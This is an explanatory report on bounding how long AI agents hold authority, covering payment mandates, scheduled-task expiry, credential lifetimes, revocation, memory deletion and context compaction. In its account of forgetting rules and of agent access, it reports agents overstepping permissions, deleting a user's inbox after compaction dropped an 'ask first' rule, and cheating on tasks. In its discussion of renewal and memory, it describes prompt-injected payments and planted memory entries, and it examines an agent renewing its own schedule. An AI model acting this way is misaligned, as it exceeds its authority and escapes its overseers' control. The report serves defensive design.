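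Task completion is in principle the most natural limit, provided that someone other than the agent decides when the task is complete. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is for agents that shop, the merchant makes part of that decision. The user first signs an open mandate, which states what the agent may buy. The example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* is one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a named shop. When the agent finds an offer that fits, it signs a closed mandate for that checkout. The merchant checks the closed mandate against the open one and returns a signed receipt. The agent then reduces what remains of the open mandate, often to nothing.

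An expiry date backs up this procedure. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the sneaker mandate lasts one hour. The expiry matters because AP2 relies on the shopping agent not to present a mandate again unless it has received a rejection, yet the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. If a mandate allows several shops, a shop can't tell from the mandate alone whether another has already accepted it. The company that supplies the payment details can more easily notice a second purchase, and the one-hour limit restricts how long a misbehaving agent has to attempt one.

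AP2 is also still changing. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, says that version 0.2 differs from the design described in press coverage of version 0.1, and that AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

### Leases with a final end

If a principal can extend a mandate any number of times, its end date doesn't limit how long it can last in total. McGuinness avoids this by making expiry final. To continue the invoice work in January, the agent needs a new mandate, and the approver has to see and accept the permissions again. Kroehl describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a company in Singapore's framework. Before each cycle of work, a person issues the agent a new credential that lists the records it may open and the most it may spend.

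*ERC-8370*, a draft posted for comment on an Ethereum developers' forum, is meant to allow renewal while still fixing the total. An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) is a proposed convention for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The draft covers agents that hold money there and create copies of themselves to work in parallel. Most existing limits apply to one account, so an agent can escape them by making a copy with a new account. Under ERC-8370, a copy's mandate can be no broader than its parent's. Kroehl applies the same rule to time, so an envelope that one agent issues to another can't outlast the issuer's own.

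Renewal was a problem for this design because nothing in it was supposed to loosen. *ERC-8370* therefore fixes the length and number of periods, and so the final end date, when the agent is created. With twelve one-week periods, a guardian (the party that decides on renewal) can say yes or no each week but can't grant a two-week period or a thirteenth week, however well the agent performs. If the work needs more than twelve weeks, a new agent with a new grant must replace the old one, which leaves a dated decision on record. This helps only if the guardian gives the new grant more thought than a weekly renewal. If the guardian can create a replacement with one click, the end date is little more than a reminder to do so.

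The proposer asks whether some deployments need a ceiling that can be revised, and whether even a yes-or-no decision on renewal gives the guardian too much discretion. The proposer expects the most trouble from families of agents whose periods end on different days. Suppose an agent with weekly periods makes a copy on day six, and the guardian refuses to renew the original on day seven. If the copy inherits only the three fixed values, its first week runs to day thirteen, and on day twelve it can make another copy. The family could continue until the final end, or until it reaches the limit on generations, without the guardian ever approving a renewal. A rule that no copy's current period may outlast its parent's would prevent this.

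Spending limits have a worse problem with copies. In a test of the existing contract, an agent with a cap of 100 and two further generations could spend 300 in total, because each new agent began its own count at zero. By contrast, ten copies whose mandates end on Friday all stop on Friday, although together they can do ten times as much work before then.

The lease is still only an idea, because the deployed contract stores a setting meant to require renewal but never reads it. ERC-8370 is not the only candidate. Another ERC proposal, the Asset-Enforced Spend Mandate, combines an expiry date with a cap on each transaction and instant revocation, but leaves limits on total spending over a period to an extension. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* began with 611 proposal files and warns that titles in this area are misleading.

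### Claude Code's seven-day rule

In Claude Code, a user can type /loop with an interval and an instruction, such as checking the new release every half hour, and the program repeats the instruction while the session stays open. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, when such a task reaches its seven-day limit, it runs one last time and then deletes itself.

The rule limits only a task's duration, so in seven days a half-hourly task runs about 336 times and a task that repeats every minute up to 10,080 times. The seven days include time when the program is closed and the task can't run. If the user reopens the session, Claude Code restores tasks that haven't expired but doesn't make up missed runs.

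Expiry doesn't interrupt work in progress either. The final run has the same permissions as the others, so the release watcher could begin a large repair during that run. No scheduled task would then be left to check the changed program.

The limit was originally three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*, which reported on the new feature, and Classmethod's *Regular task automation*, which tested version 2.1.71 of the program. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an automated summary of changes to the documentation, still reported three days on 23 March 2026. A copy of Anthropic's page that a third-party wiki saved on 12 May gives seven, so the change came between those two dates. Both versions of the page justify the limit in the same words, as a bound on forgotten loops. Neither gives a reason for choosing three days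 or seven, and the current page does not explain the change. A plausible cause is that users wanted longer jobs, but the page does not confirm this.

ToolRegistry Hub's *Cron Tool*, an open-source scheduler for agents, also ends repeating jobs after seven days. It can save jobs to a file so that they survive a restart, but its documentation does not exempt saved jobs from the seven-day limit. Anthropic directs users who need a task to run for more than seven days to cancel and recreate it or to use one of its durable schedulers. One runs tasks on the user's computer without an open session. The other runs them on remote machines, by default Anthropic's own, and Anthropic suggests it for work such as reviewing proposed code changes every morning.

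The expiry rule thus applies to the tasks a person is most likely to be watching. A /loop task needs the user's machine and an open session, and it follows that session's permission rules. Remote tasks need neither and run without permission prompts, yet Anthropic recommends them for lasting work. A reasonable defence is that people type a /loop command in seconds and forget it, whereas they set up a remote task deliberately. But a remote task can also be forgotten once the employee who set it up has changed jobs.

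### Who can renew

Claude Code's scheduler gives Claude three tools: CronCreate makes a task, CronList shows existing tasks, and CronDelete cancels one. A user who wants another week can ask Claude to recreate the task, so Claude has the tool to restart its own time limit.

Claude could recreate an expiring task without a hidden motive. If the user told the release watcher to keep the software healthy until further notice, doing so on day six could look like part of the job. The limit of fifty tasks per session wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would need only one task at a time. An administrator can switch off the scheduler, which removes the scheduling tools but also stops useful schedules. Requiring a person's approval for each new repeating task would be a narrower remedy.

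In some loops, the agent already decides after every run whether to continue. If the user gives no interval, Claude either schedules the next run for between a minute and an hour later or ends the loop because it considers the task complete. If it does neither, Anthropic's program wakes it once more about twenty minutes later and ends the loop unless Claude schedules another run. The seven-day expiry still applies, whatever Claude decides.

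The seven-day rule protects against forgotten tasks as long as the agent doesn't extend them on its own initiative. It does little to stop an agent that has a reason to continue, though an attentive user might notice an entry in the task list. The rule wasn't built to stop such agents, and Anthropic claims only that it protects against forgetting.

The payment and authorization proposals do more to keep agents from renewing their own authority. AP2 requires the user's consent screen to run on deterministic code, with no language model. If the agent's provider signs mandates for the user, the agent must have no access to the signing key except through that screen. McGuinness requires the authorization server to verify the approver's identity, and an agent can't obtain new authority by citing an old mandate's number. Under Kroehl's rules, an agent with permission to delegate can write a new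 envelope for a helper or a copy of itself, but that envelope can't end later than the agent's own.

The agent still drafts the request that a person approves. AP2's shopping agent assembles the mandate that the user signs, and McGuinness's invoice agent submits a task description that already contains the end date. An agent could ask for eleven weeks when one would do. McGuinness requires the consent screen to show the end date and to visibly separate the agent's wording from the permissions that the server has worked out. This helps approvers who read the screen, and a server could also protect those who don't by capping the length of every mandate, whatever the agent requests.

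## Short-lived credentials, narrow permissions and removing old agents

Approving a mandate doesn't by itself let an agent into any system. The agent's software must first turn the approval into credentials, the digital keys and tokens that services accept, and credentials have lifetimes of their own. For the release watcher and its week-long mandate, a typical sequence is:

1. The watcher's software presents a signed statement from the platform it runs on. This identifies the program but gives it no access to anything.
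2. An authorization server checks the statement and the engineer's approval, then issues an access token that lasts fifteen minutes.
3. The token carries a scope, which is a list of permitted operations, such as reading the logs and writing to one code repository.
4. The software attaches the token to every request. The code server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the request, and refuses if any check fails.
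5. The authorization server has also issued a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that only this server accepts. Just before the fifteen minutes run out, the software exchanges it for a new access token.

Each access token lasts fifteen minutes, so the watcher uses 672 in a week. The engineer made only one decision, before the first token was issued. The other 671 come from an automatic exchange between two programs, neither of which checks whether the release still needs watching. This could continue for a year if the refresh token lasted that long.

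The short lifetime does limit how long a thief can use a stolen access token. Someone who copies the token five minutes after the server issues it has ten minutes to use it. But someone who copies the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, unless the server also demands a secret key that the thief lacks. A static API key, a fixed password for programs, is worse still, because it works for anyone who holds it until somebody cancels it.

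To limit how long the watcher can operate, the company would have to change the refresh step. The authorization server could look up the task in the company's work-tracking system at each refresh and refuse once someone has closed it. Alternatively, the refresh token could expire every day unless the engineer renewed it, which would take six renewals over the week. After a refusal, the watcher keeps access until its current access token expires. With fifteen-minute tokens, that happens within fifteen minutes of the task's closing, but with twelve-hour tokens the watcher could carry on overnight. As with mandates that end on completion, someone other than the agent must be able to close the task.

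### Authorization decay

A permission can be valid at one point but become stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds, for example because the user changes the instructions or the data becomes more sensitive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization decay. A token, like a mandate, can expire too late or too early, and renewing it halfway through the task doesn't necessarily make anyone reconsider what the permission was for. The paper lists several remedies, based on a review of 89 sources, but doesn't test them.

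A task-scoped grant gives permission for one job. An ordinary scope, such as permission to read files, doesn't specify the purpose, who may receive the contents or when the task is complete. Zhu and Cai want a grant to specify much of what McGuinness's mandate records, as well as whether the agent may pass the grant on and which approvals it needs. The watcher might then be allowed to change only this release's repository, and only until Friday. It is hard to translate an instruction such as "keep the release healthy" into a precise list of permissions. If the list is too narrow, it blocks useful repairs, and if it is too broad, the agent again has more access than the job needs. An agent can also gain new abilities under an unchanged grant when a tool it already uses adds functions, so Surapani and colleagues want such changes to require fresh approval.

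A maximum-use count might allow the watcher five changes to the code before its credential stops working. But a single change can break the release, and if the company ends the job early by withdrawing the release on Tuesday, the watcher can still make any changes it hasn't used, such as the last three. The credential therefore needs an expiry date as well.

A re-authorization checkpoint halts the agent until someone decides whether it may continue. Unlike an automatic refresh, it makes someone consider whether the job still needs doing. Surapani and colleagues observe that an action that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth, so a checkpoint could come after a set number of steps as well as a set number of days. If checkpoints come too often, though, people may grant broad approvals to avoid them.

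Event-triggered revocation ends a permission when circumstances change. The triggers that Surapani and colleagues suggest include the end of the task, a new model or new instructions, a leaked credential and an unusual pattern of requests. This remedy fits the problem most closely because few of the changes that make a permission stale happen on a schedule, but it depends on someone or something noticing the event. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, add that a request can always arrive while a revocation is still on its way, so a service should check the permission's current state before it acts. In their view, a grant should end when its justification does. A fixed duration is a practical backstop that limits how long anyone can use a stale grant.

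Organisations choosing among these remedies have little finished official guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still inviting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence), to help decide whether to build a demonstration. The OpenID Foundation, which is behind a widely used login standard, also announced a study of unsolved problems by one of its groups in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025).

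### Ending access when a subtask ends

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents and tests PORTICO, a form of event-triggered revocation for coding agents. The title refers to temporary permissions that outlast the subtask that justified them. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and enforces a contract fixed before the task starts. The contract lists the files the agent may use from the outset, the further files it may request, the events that end that extra access, and what is forbidden throughout.

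In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program's API file and carry it through to the serialization file. It starts with access to the API file and its tests. When it asks for the serialization file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, the specified kind of access and the duration of that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the options the model sees and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Requests to read some packaging notes fail throughout because no rule allows them.

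The agent can't extend a grant by claiming that it has more to do. PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by an authenticated person. To regain access to the serialization file, the agent needs both a new request and a new trusted event.

To isolate the effect of ending access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In another six cases, a prewritten sequence of actions included an attempt to write through an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them. The results were the same in six runs where planted text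 told a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to reuse its handle. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own.

Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with simpler restrictions, running Qwen3-Coder five times on each task. One set of 17 tasks placed tempting but forbidden resources within reach. Many of the 37 tasks in another set required access beyond the starting files.

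| Access given to the agent | Runs with a forbidden action (17 tasks) | Runs completed (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| Sandbox restricting files, processes and network | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

The starting permissions alone were safe but often too narrow to finish the work. Temporary grants recovered most of the lost completions, bringing the total to 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the fixed list. Because the same contract set the rules and defined a violation, the zero violation counts show that PORTICO enforced its contracts, not that the contracts were good.

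The results on real software were less favourable. On fourteen tasks from public Python projects, no forbidden action occurred under any arrangement, including full access, so PORTICO showed no safety advantage. In a supplementary test of 42 pairings of task and model, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that didn't request access again.

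Hiding an expired permission might also stop an agent from making plans that rely on it, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of 20 runs, agents that could still see a broad range of options made 84 blocked attempts, compared with 67 for agents under PORTICO. In a smaller check, the agents with the broader view made fewer blocked attempts, 39 compared with 48. Ending a permission doesn't remove anything from the model's context, so the agent may still know the file's name and whatever it read there.

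### Permissions passed to sub-agents

An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent must also give it some permission. As with Kroehl's envelopes, that permission should not exceed or outlast the agent's own, and the same holds at every step of a chain. If the release watcher starts a helper and the helper starts another, the engineer's Friday deadline still applies to all three.

Macaroons, a type of token that Surapani and colleagues discuss, let a parent narrow a permission without going back to the issuer. The issuer creates a signature s from a secret key. To add a restriction c, such as "only until noon on Wednesday", the parent computes a new signature:

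s′ = HMAC(s, c)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The parent passes on s′ and the list of restrictions, but not s. The service recomputes the signature from the original key and accepts the token only if the signature matches and every restriction holds. The sub-agent can add restrictions, but it would need s to remove the Wednesday limit.

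This works only if the parent passes on the narrow token. Bucci and colleagues warn that banning delegation outright makes matters worse, because agents then share their full credentials. They also point out that an agent with permissions from several sources can combine them in ways nobody intended. For example, a helper allowed to read customer records for one job and send email for another could email the records to an outsider.

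Surapani and colleagues give an example of permissions growing when one agent delegates to another. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The sub-agent has its own valid credential, so the payment goes through. Expiry would offer little protection, since the sequence could take seconds. If the sub-agent's permission had come only from the original read-only grant, the payment would have failed.

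A child can also outlast its parent if someone stops the parent early. Suppose the engineer cancels the watcher on Wednesday, its process exits and the server revokes its token. A repair it sent to a deployment service on Tuesday may still be queued, and a helper may hold a separate credential. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that none of these three confirmations shows that the work can no longer act.

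The protocol starts at the authorization server, which retires the engineer's grant so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then blocks any further action that depends on the grant and signs a report on the work it had already accepted. A coordinator declares the grant finished only when every required report has arrived and all messages between services are accounted for. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits. A helper that also works for another engineer can continue under that engineer's separate approval, provided that the system explicitly moves its work to that approval.

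Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 prewritten cases without connecting it to any real service. An action already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the grant without barriers. Retiring the grant and adding barriers blocked the action in two runs, and the block also held after a restart and against an outdated process. The tests are small, and Zhu and Wang both have ties to a company, Accentrust. The protocol can't certify a service that provides neither a barrier nor a reliable report.

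### Removing agents that have finished

Deprovisioning means removing an agent's accounts, keys and permissions once nobody needs the agent. If the engineer cancels only the watcher's access token, its software uses the refresh token to get another, so she needs to stop the schedule and block new tokens before cancelling existing ones, including those of any helpers. She then needs to cancel any static keys the watcher used. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent has no access, but investigators can still read its record.

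An organisation can't remove an agent unless someone knows it exists. An agent becomes orphaned when its owner changes jobs or its project closes but its credentials keep working. Surapani and colleagues describe a further problem, the shadow agent, which the organisation never registered. An employee might connect an assistant through a personal login or a key pasted into a script. The services it uses may receive only a generic key, so nobody can tell whose agent it is or whether it is safe to remove. Registration should therefore record an agent's owner, purpose, permitted tools and any sub-agents it may create. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome procedures drive people to create agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration.

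The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens in 2025 shows what can happen when access stays open. Drift is Salesloft's chat agent for company websites. OAuth tokens kept it connected to Salesforce, where Drift's customers stored records of their own clients. According to a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves exported customers' data from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

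If the intruders took the tokens by the end of June, the stolen access was still usable more than five weeks later. Short-lived access tokens alone might not have prevented this, because the thieves reportedly also had refresh tokens (The Hacker News, 2025). Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which would invalidate the old tokens, but its notice didn't mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who reconnected therefore invalidated the old tokens without learning that they should check what had already been accessed with them.

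SpyCloud, a security firm, may have been exposed through a product it no longer used. In a statement that Cyber Daily dates to 1 September, it disclosed possible unauthorised access to its Salesforce data and described itself as previously a customer of Salesloft and Drift. If it had stopped using Drift before the August theft, removing the connection then would have protected it, but it may have left only after the theft. Customers still using Drift needed the connection, so they would have had to limit how long a stolen credential kept working. The chat agent took no part in the theft, so the case is evidence about credentials, not about how agents behave.

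### When other credentials are within reach

The thieves also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys, according to Larsen and colleagues. Revoking Drift's tokens wouldn't have cancelled any keys they found. An agent's access lasts as long as the longest-lived credential it can reach. If the release watcher has a fifteen-minute token but can read a configuration file containing a permanent key, its access is effectively permanent.

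An agent still pursuing its goal when a token expires might find a key in a file, use a helper that has its own account or persuade a person to lend it access. Bucci and colleagues refer to documented cases of language-model agents exceeding their permissions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in systems. These cases show that this can happen but give little indication of how often.

Expiry still ends the agent's ordinary access, and designers can make other credentials harder to use. Proof-of-possession tokens, like Kroehl's envelopes, are useless to a thief who copies them without the matching secret key. If the harness holds the credentials and attaches them to approved requests, the model may never see a key to copy. Neither measure shows that the agent chose an action for an authorised purpose, as Surapani and colleagues point out for proof of possession.

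Object-capability systems go further by letting a program use only the resources it has received references to, with no general account that could give it wider access. When a reference expires, the program loses access to that resource unless it holds or receives another reference to it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces these rules all the way from the user to the final tool.

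## Memory that expires and sessions that reset

Unlike an expired key, which takes away an agent's access but leaves its notes, a memory limit removes information the agent needs to carry on while leaving its access in place. Designers usually delete old material because a model can read only so much at once. Memory limits also appeal to people worried about long-term plans, because an agent seems unlikely to pursue a plan it can't remember.

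### Where an agent keeps its state

A language model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent carries forward has to be stored somewhere. The context window holds the current instructions, conversation and tool results. Its size is fixed at about 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) for some models and a million for others. When it is nearly full, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. A memory store holds entries that the harness can search in later sessions and copy into the context. The agent also leaves traces in its environment, such as files, code comments, scheduled tasks and emails.

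Each common limit deletes only some of this:

| Limit | What it deletes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The context window, including any summary in it | The memory store and the environment |
| Cap on turns | The same, once the conversation reaches a set length | The same |
| Time-to-live on entries | Memory entries older than a set age | Newer entries, and copies of the old ones |
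| Decay by disuse | Often nothing, because unused entries only drop out of search results | The entries themselves |
| Deletion at task end | The task's entries and, if the designer includes them, its files | Delivered work and sent messages |

Decay lowers an entry's weight but doesn't delete it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, points out that such an entry can still turn up under the right query. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), between 11.1% and 66.5% of entries ended up inactive, depending on the setting, but the system kept them all and only excluded them from searches. Deletion also has to cover copies. If the release watcher summarises a note on Tuesday and the note expires on Wednesday, the summary still contains the note's information. Some experimental systems write experience into the model's own weights,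 and Ding and colleagues note that nobody can delete a single fact from there.

### A retention rule, step by step

A retention rule determines which entries in the memory store survive. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, recommend deleting records that an agent seldom retrieves, along with records that have led to poor results. Adding an expiry date gives a rule that a harness could apply to every entry each night (the thresholds are only for illustration):

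1. If the entry has reached its expiry date, delete it.
2. If the entry is at least three days old and the agent hasn't retrieved it in the past three days, delete it.
3. If the agent has used the entry at least three times and fewer than half of those uses went well, delete it.
4. Otherwise, keep it.

Suppose the release watcher stores four entries on Monday:

| Entry | Expires | Use by Thursday night | Outcome |
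|---|---|---|---|
| "The test server is offline until Tuesday noon" | Tuesday | Once, on Monday | Deleted on Tuesday by step 1 |
| "The error spike came from a wrong setting on server 4" | Friday | Three times, twice with success | Kept |
| "If checkout is slow, restart the payment service" | Friday | Once on Tuesday and twice on Thursday, with one success | Deleted on Thursday by step 3 |
| "Never restart the database without asking" | Friday | None | Deleted on Thursday by step 2 |

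The rule handles the first two entries well, but it deletes the warning about the database because the watcher has had no trouble with the database and so no reason to look the warning up. When the database fails on Friday, the watcher still has permission to restart it but no longer has the instruction to ask first. Xiong and colleagues designed their deletion strategy for records of past tasks, not for instructions, so a designer who stores both together needs to exempt the instructions. At a minimum, a constraint should last as long as the permission it restricts.

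The payment entry raises a different problem, because restarting the service may have been the best available response to a fault that is hard to fix. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) reports a similar case in a system that pruned its own memory. Pruned memory beat larger, unpruned memory in all three experiments, but on one long conversation with a high natural error rate, the system deleted 43% of its memory and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The paper traces the failure to an assumption that a memory involved in a mistake must have caused it.

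### How much research deals with forgetting

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they cover, and a work could count under several. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it. Another operation, auditing (working out which stored items led to an action), appeared in 88 works, forgetting in 66, and rollback (undoing the effects of a bad entry) in 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires. The survey has no separate count for revoking permissions, but only 72 works covered authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

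The sample is incomplete, but the search terms probably didn't cause the imbalance. Many of the searches looked for work on deletion, rollback and authority, which should have inflated those counts. The imbalance is shrinking. Forgetting, auditing or rollback was covered by 12% of works from 2023 and 46% of those from 2026, although the 2026 figures cover only part of the year. Much of the research on forgetting concerns decay, so there is even less evidence about whether expired information is really gone.

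### Full, pruned and no memory

Experiments on task success mostly favour keeping less. Xiong and colleagues ran three agents, built mainly on the small model GPT-4o-mini, through long series of tasks. Some versions worked from a fixed set of 100 to 180 examples, and others added their own past work to memory:

| What the agent stored | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
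|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only work that was correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce a similar answer, so it copied old mistakes and then stored the copies. The best policy depended on the experimenters' answer key, which a working agent wouldn't have. That policy also selected entries by quality, which an expiry date doesn't do.

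Deleting memories by age may still be adequate in some systems. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents that bid for tasks and use records of earlier tasks to improve their bids. With a pool of 100 tasks, keeping only the most recent 10 to 25 was enough. A system can also keep the entries but show the agent fewer of them. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), an agent that saw its entire memory at every step did better than one without memory, but scored 2.8 points lower than one that saw only a relevant selection.

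The benefit of memory itself is less certain. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) compared software agents with and without memory on the same tasks. Depending on the configuration, runs with memory solved 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that it solved. Two baseline runs differed by 18.1 tasks in each direction, so any net effect of memory was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

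In the tasks closest to a long-running agent's work, later sessions depend on earlier ones. *MemoryArena* (2026) built a test with 4,850 such subtasks and found low success rates for the leading memory methods. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran part of it with a small model, every type of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on group travel planning, even with credit for partly meeting the constraints. Scores that low can't show whether expiry would help or hurt.

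Deleting an agent's memory too soon hurts its performance, at least in coding. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) removed parts of coding agents' earlier reasoning and tool results as they worked. In 16 of 42 comparisons, agents solved significantly fewer tasks with immediate deletion than with delayed deletion. In one of those 16, an agent that lost a quarter of both its reasoning and its tool results solved 31 tasks with immediate deletion and 69 with delayed deletion.

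### Stale and planted memories

The case for deletion is stronger on safety. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had models cross a simulated frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes in the ice. The agent could read the current grid as text. Its memory also described every square, but about 14% of those descriptions were out of date. GPT-4o fell into a hole in 28.0% of attempts without the memory and 74.4% with it. Checking each entry against the current grid first, and removing those that conflicted, cut the figure to 31.6%.

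Deleting everything therefore worked about as well as careful filtering, but the test favoured deletion because the current grid contained all the information the agent needed. An expiry date would not have distinguished true entries from false ones, since the agent had recorded them all at the same time. The release watcher's case differs because Monday's explanation of a fault may appear nowhere else.

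Harm can also build up when every entry in an agent's memory is true. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical office assistant that stores one patient's treatment details and months later includes them in a reply to another patient with the same disease. To measure the effect, they froze the agent's memory at successive lengths and gave it the same requests each time. They counted an unsafe reply only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from the memory.

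In two simulated offices, the rate of such replies typically rose with the amount of history. Designs that searched widely through old material reached about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only recent history stayed at 10% to 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are far above what ordinary users would see. The comparison between designs is more useful, and short memories did better. Most of the increase remained when the history was shuffled, which suggests that the amount of stored material is the main cause.

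Summaries also caused problems. In one case, an assistant read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and it stored the range. When a third employee asked, it promised her £20,000. Deleting the two original emails would not have prevented this.

An outsider can also plant an entry on purpose. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most of the agents it tested were vulnerable to harmful entries planted in their memory, apparently because they trusted whatever they retrieved. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently authoritative". According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the security organisation OWASP recommends that suspicious entries expire automatically. Expiry limits how many later sessions an entry can affect, but an entry could still trigger a payment in the first session that uses it.

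### Forgetting the rules

Deleting memory can remove constraints as well as plans. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of the model on a task). After OpenAI trained a model to remember better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures for this, but other researchers have since measured the effect.

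*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an incident that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described in February 2026. She said she had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. In the reconstruction, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the rule (about 37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

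Summaries tend to lose rules such as "ask first" because a model needs them only to do the work acceptably, whereas it needs the goal and the next step to make progress. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found this pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of users' instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

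Repeated compaction makes the losses worse because each summary is based on the previous one. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't explain why they cheated.

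How often rules disappear depends heavily on the setting, and neither of the following figures is a general rate. In Salle and colleagues' real sessions, 81% of all constraints survived. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, 17% survived. Those tests used mostly small, openly available models, some compression methods that don't involve a language model, and conversations stitched together to about 100,000 tokens.

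Shortening an agent's context does damage when it removes the rules. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents the full context, a shortened version that kept the limits on what they could do, or a shortened version without those limits. Agents never overstepped in the first two conditions and did so substantially more often in the third. Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness attaches to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints and raised the share of compliant answers on multiple-choice tests from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Agents can still break a rule that remains in their context. When the user in the inbox experiment repeated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

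### Whether a reset ends a plan

Resetting the release watcher every night would end a month-long plan only if no file, scheduled task or message carried the plan over. Even if nothing did, the same model given the same instruction by the engineer every day may well arrive at much the same plan each time.

Salle and colleagues forced compaction at various points in agents' runs. The timing made no measurable difference to scores for two models with million-token windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even after sixteen or more compactions in a run. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 on a research task when compaction came early and about 0.60 when it came later. Compaction is milder than a full reset because the summary also carries the goal forward, so these results are only indirect evidence about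 fresh sessions.

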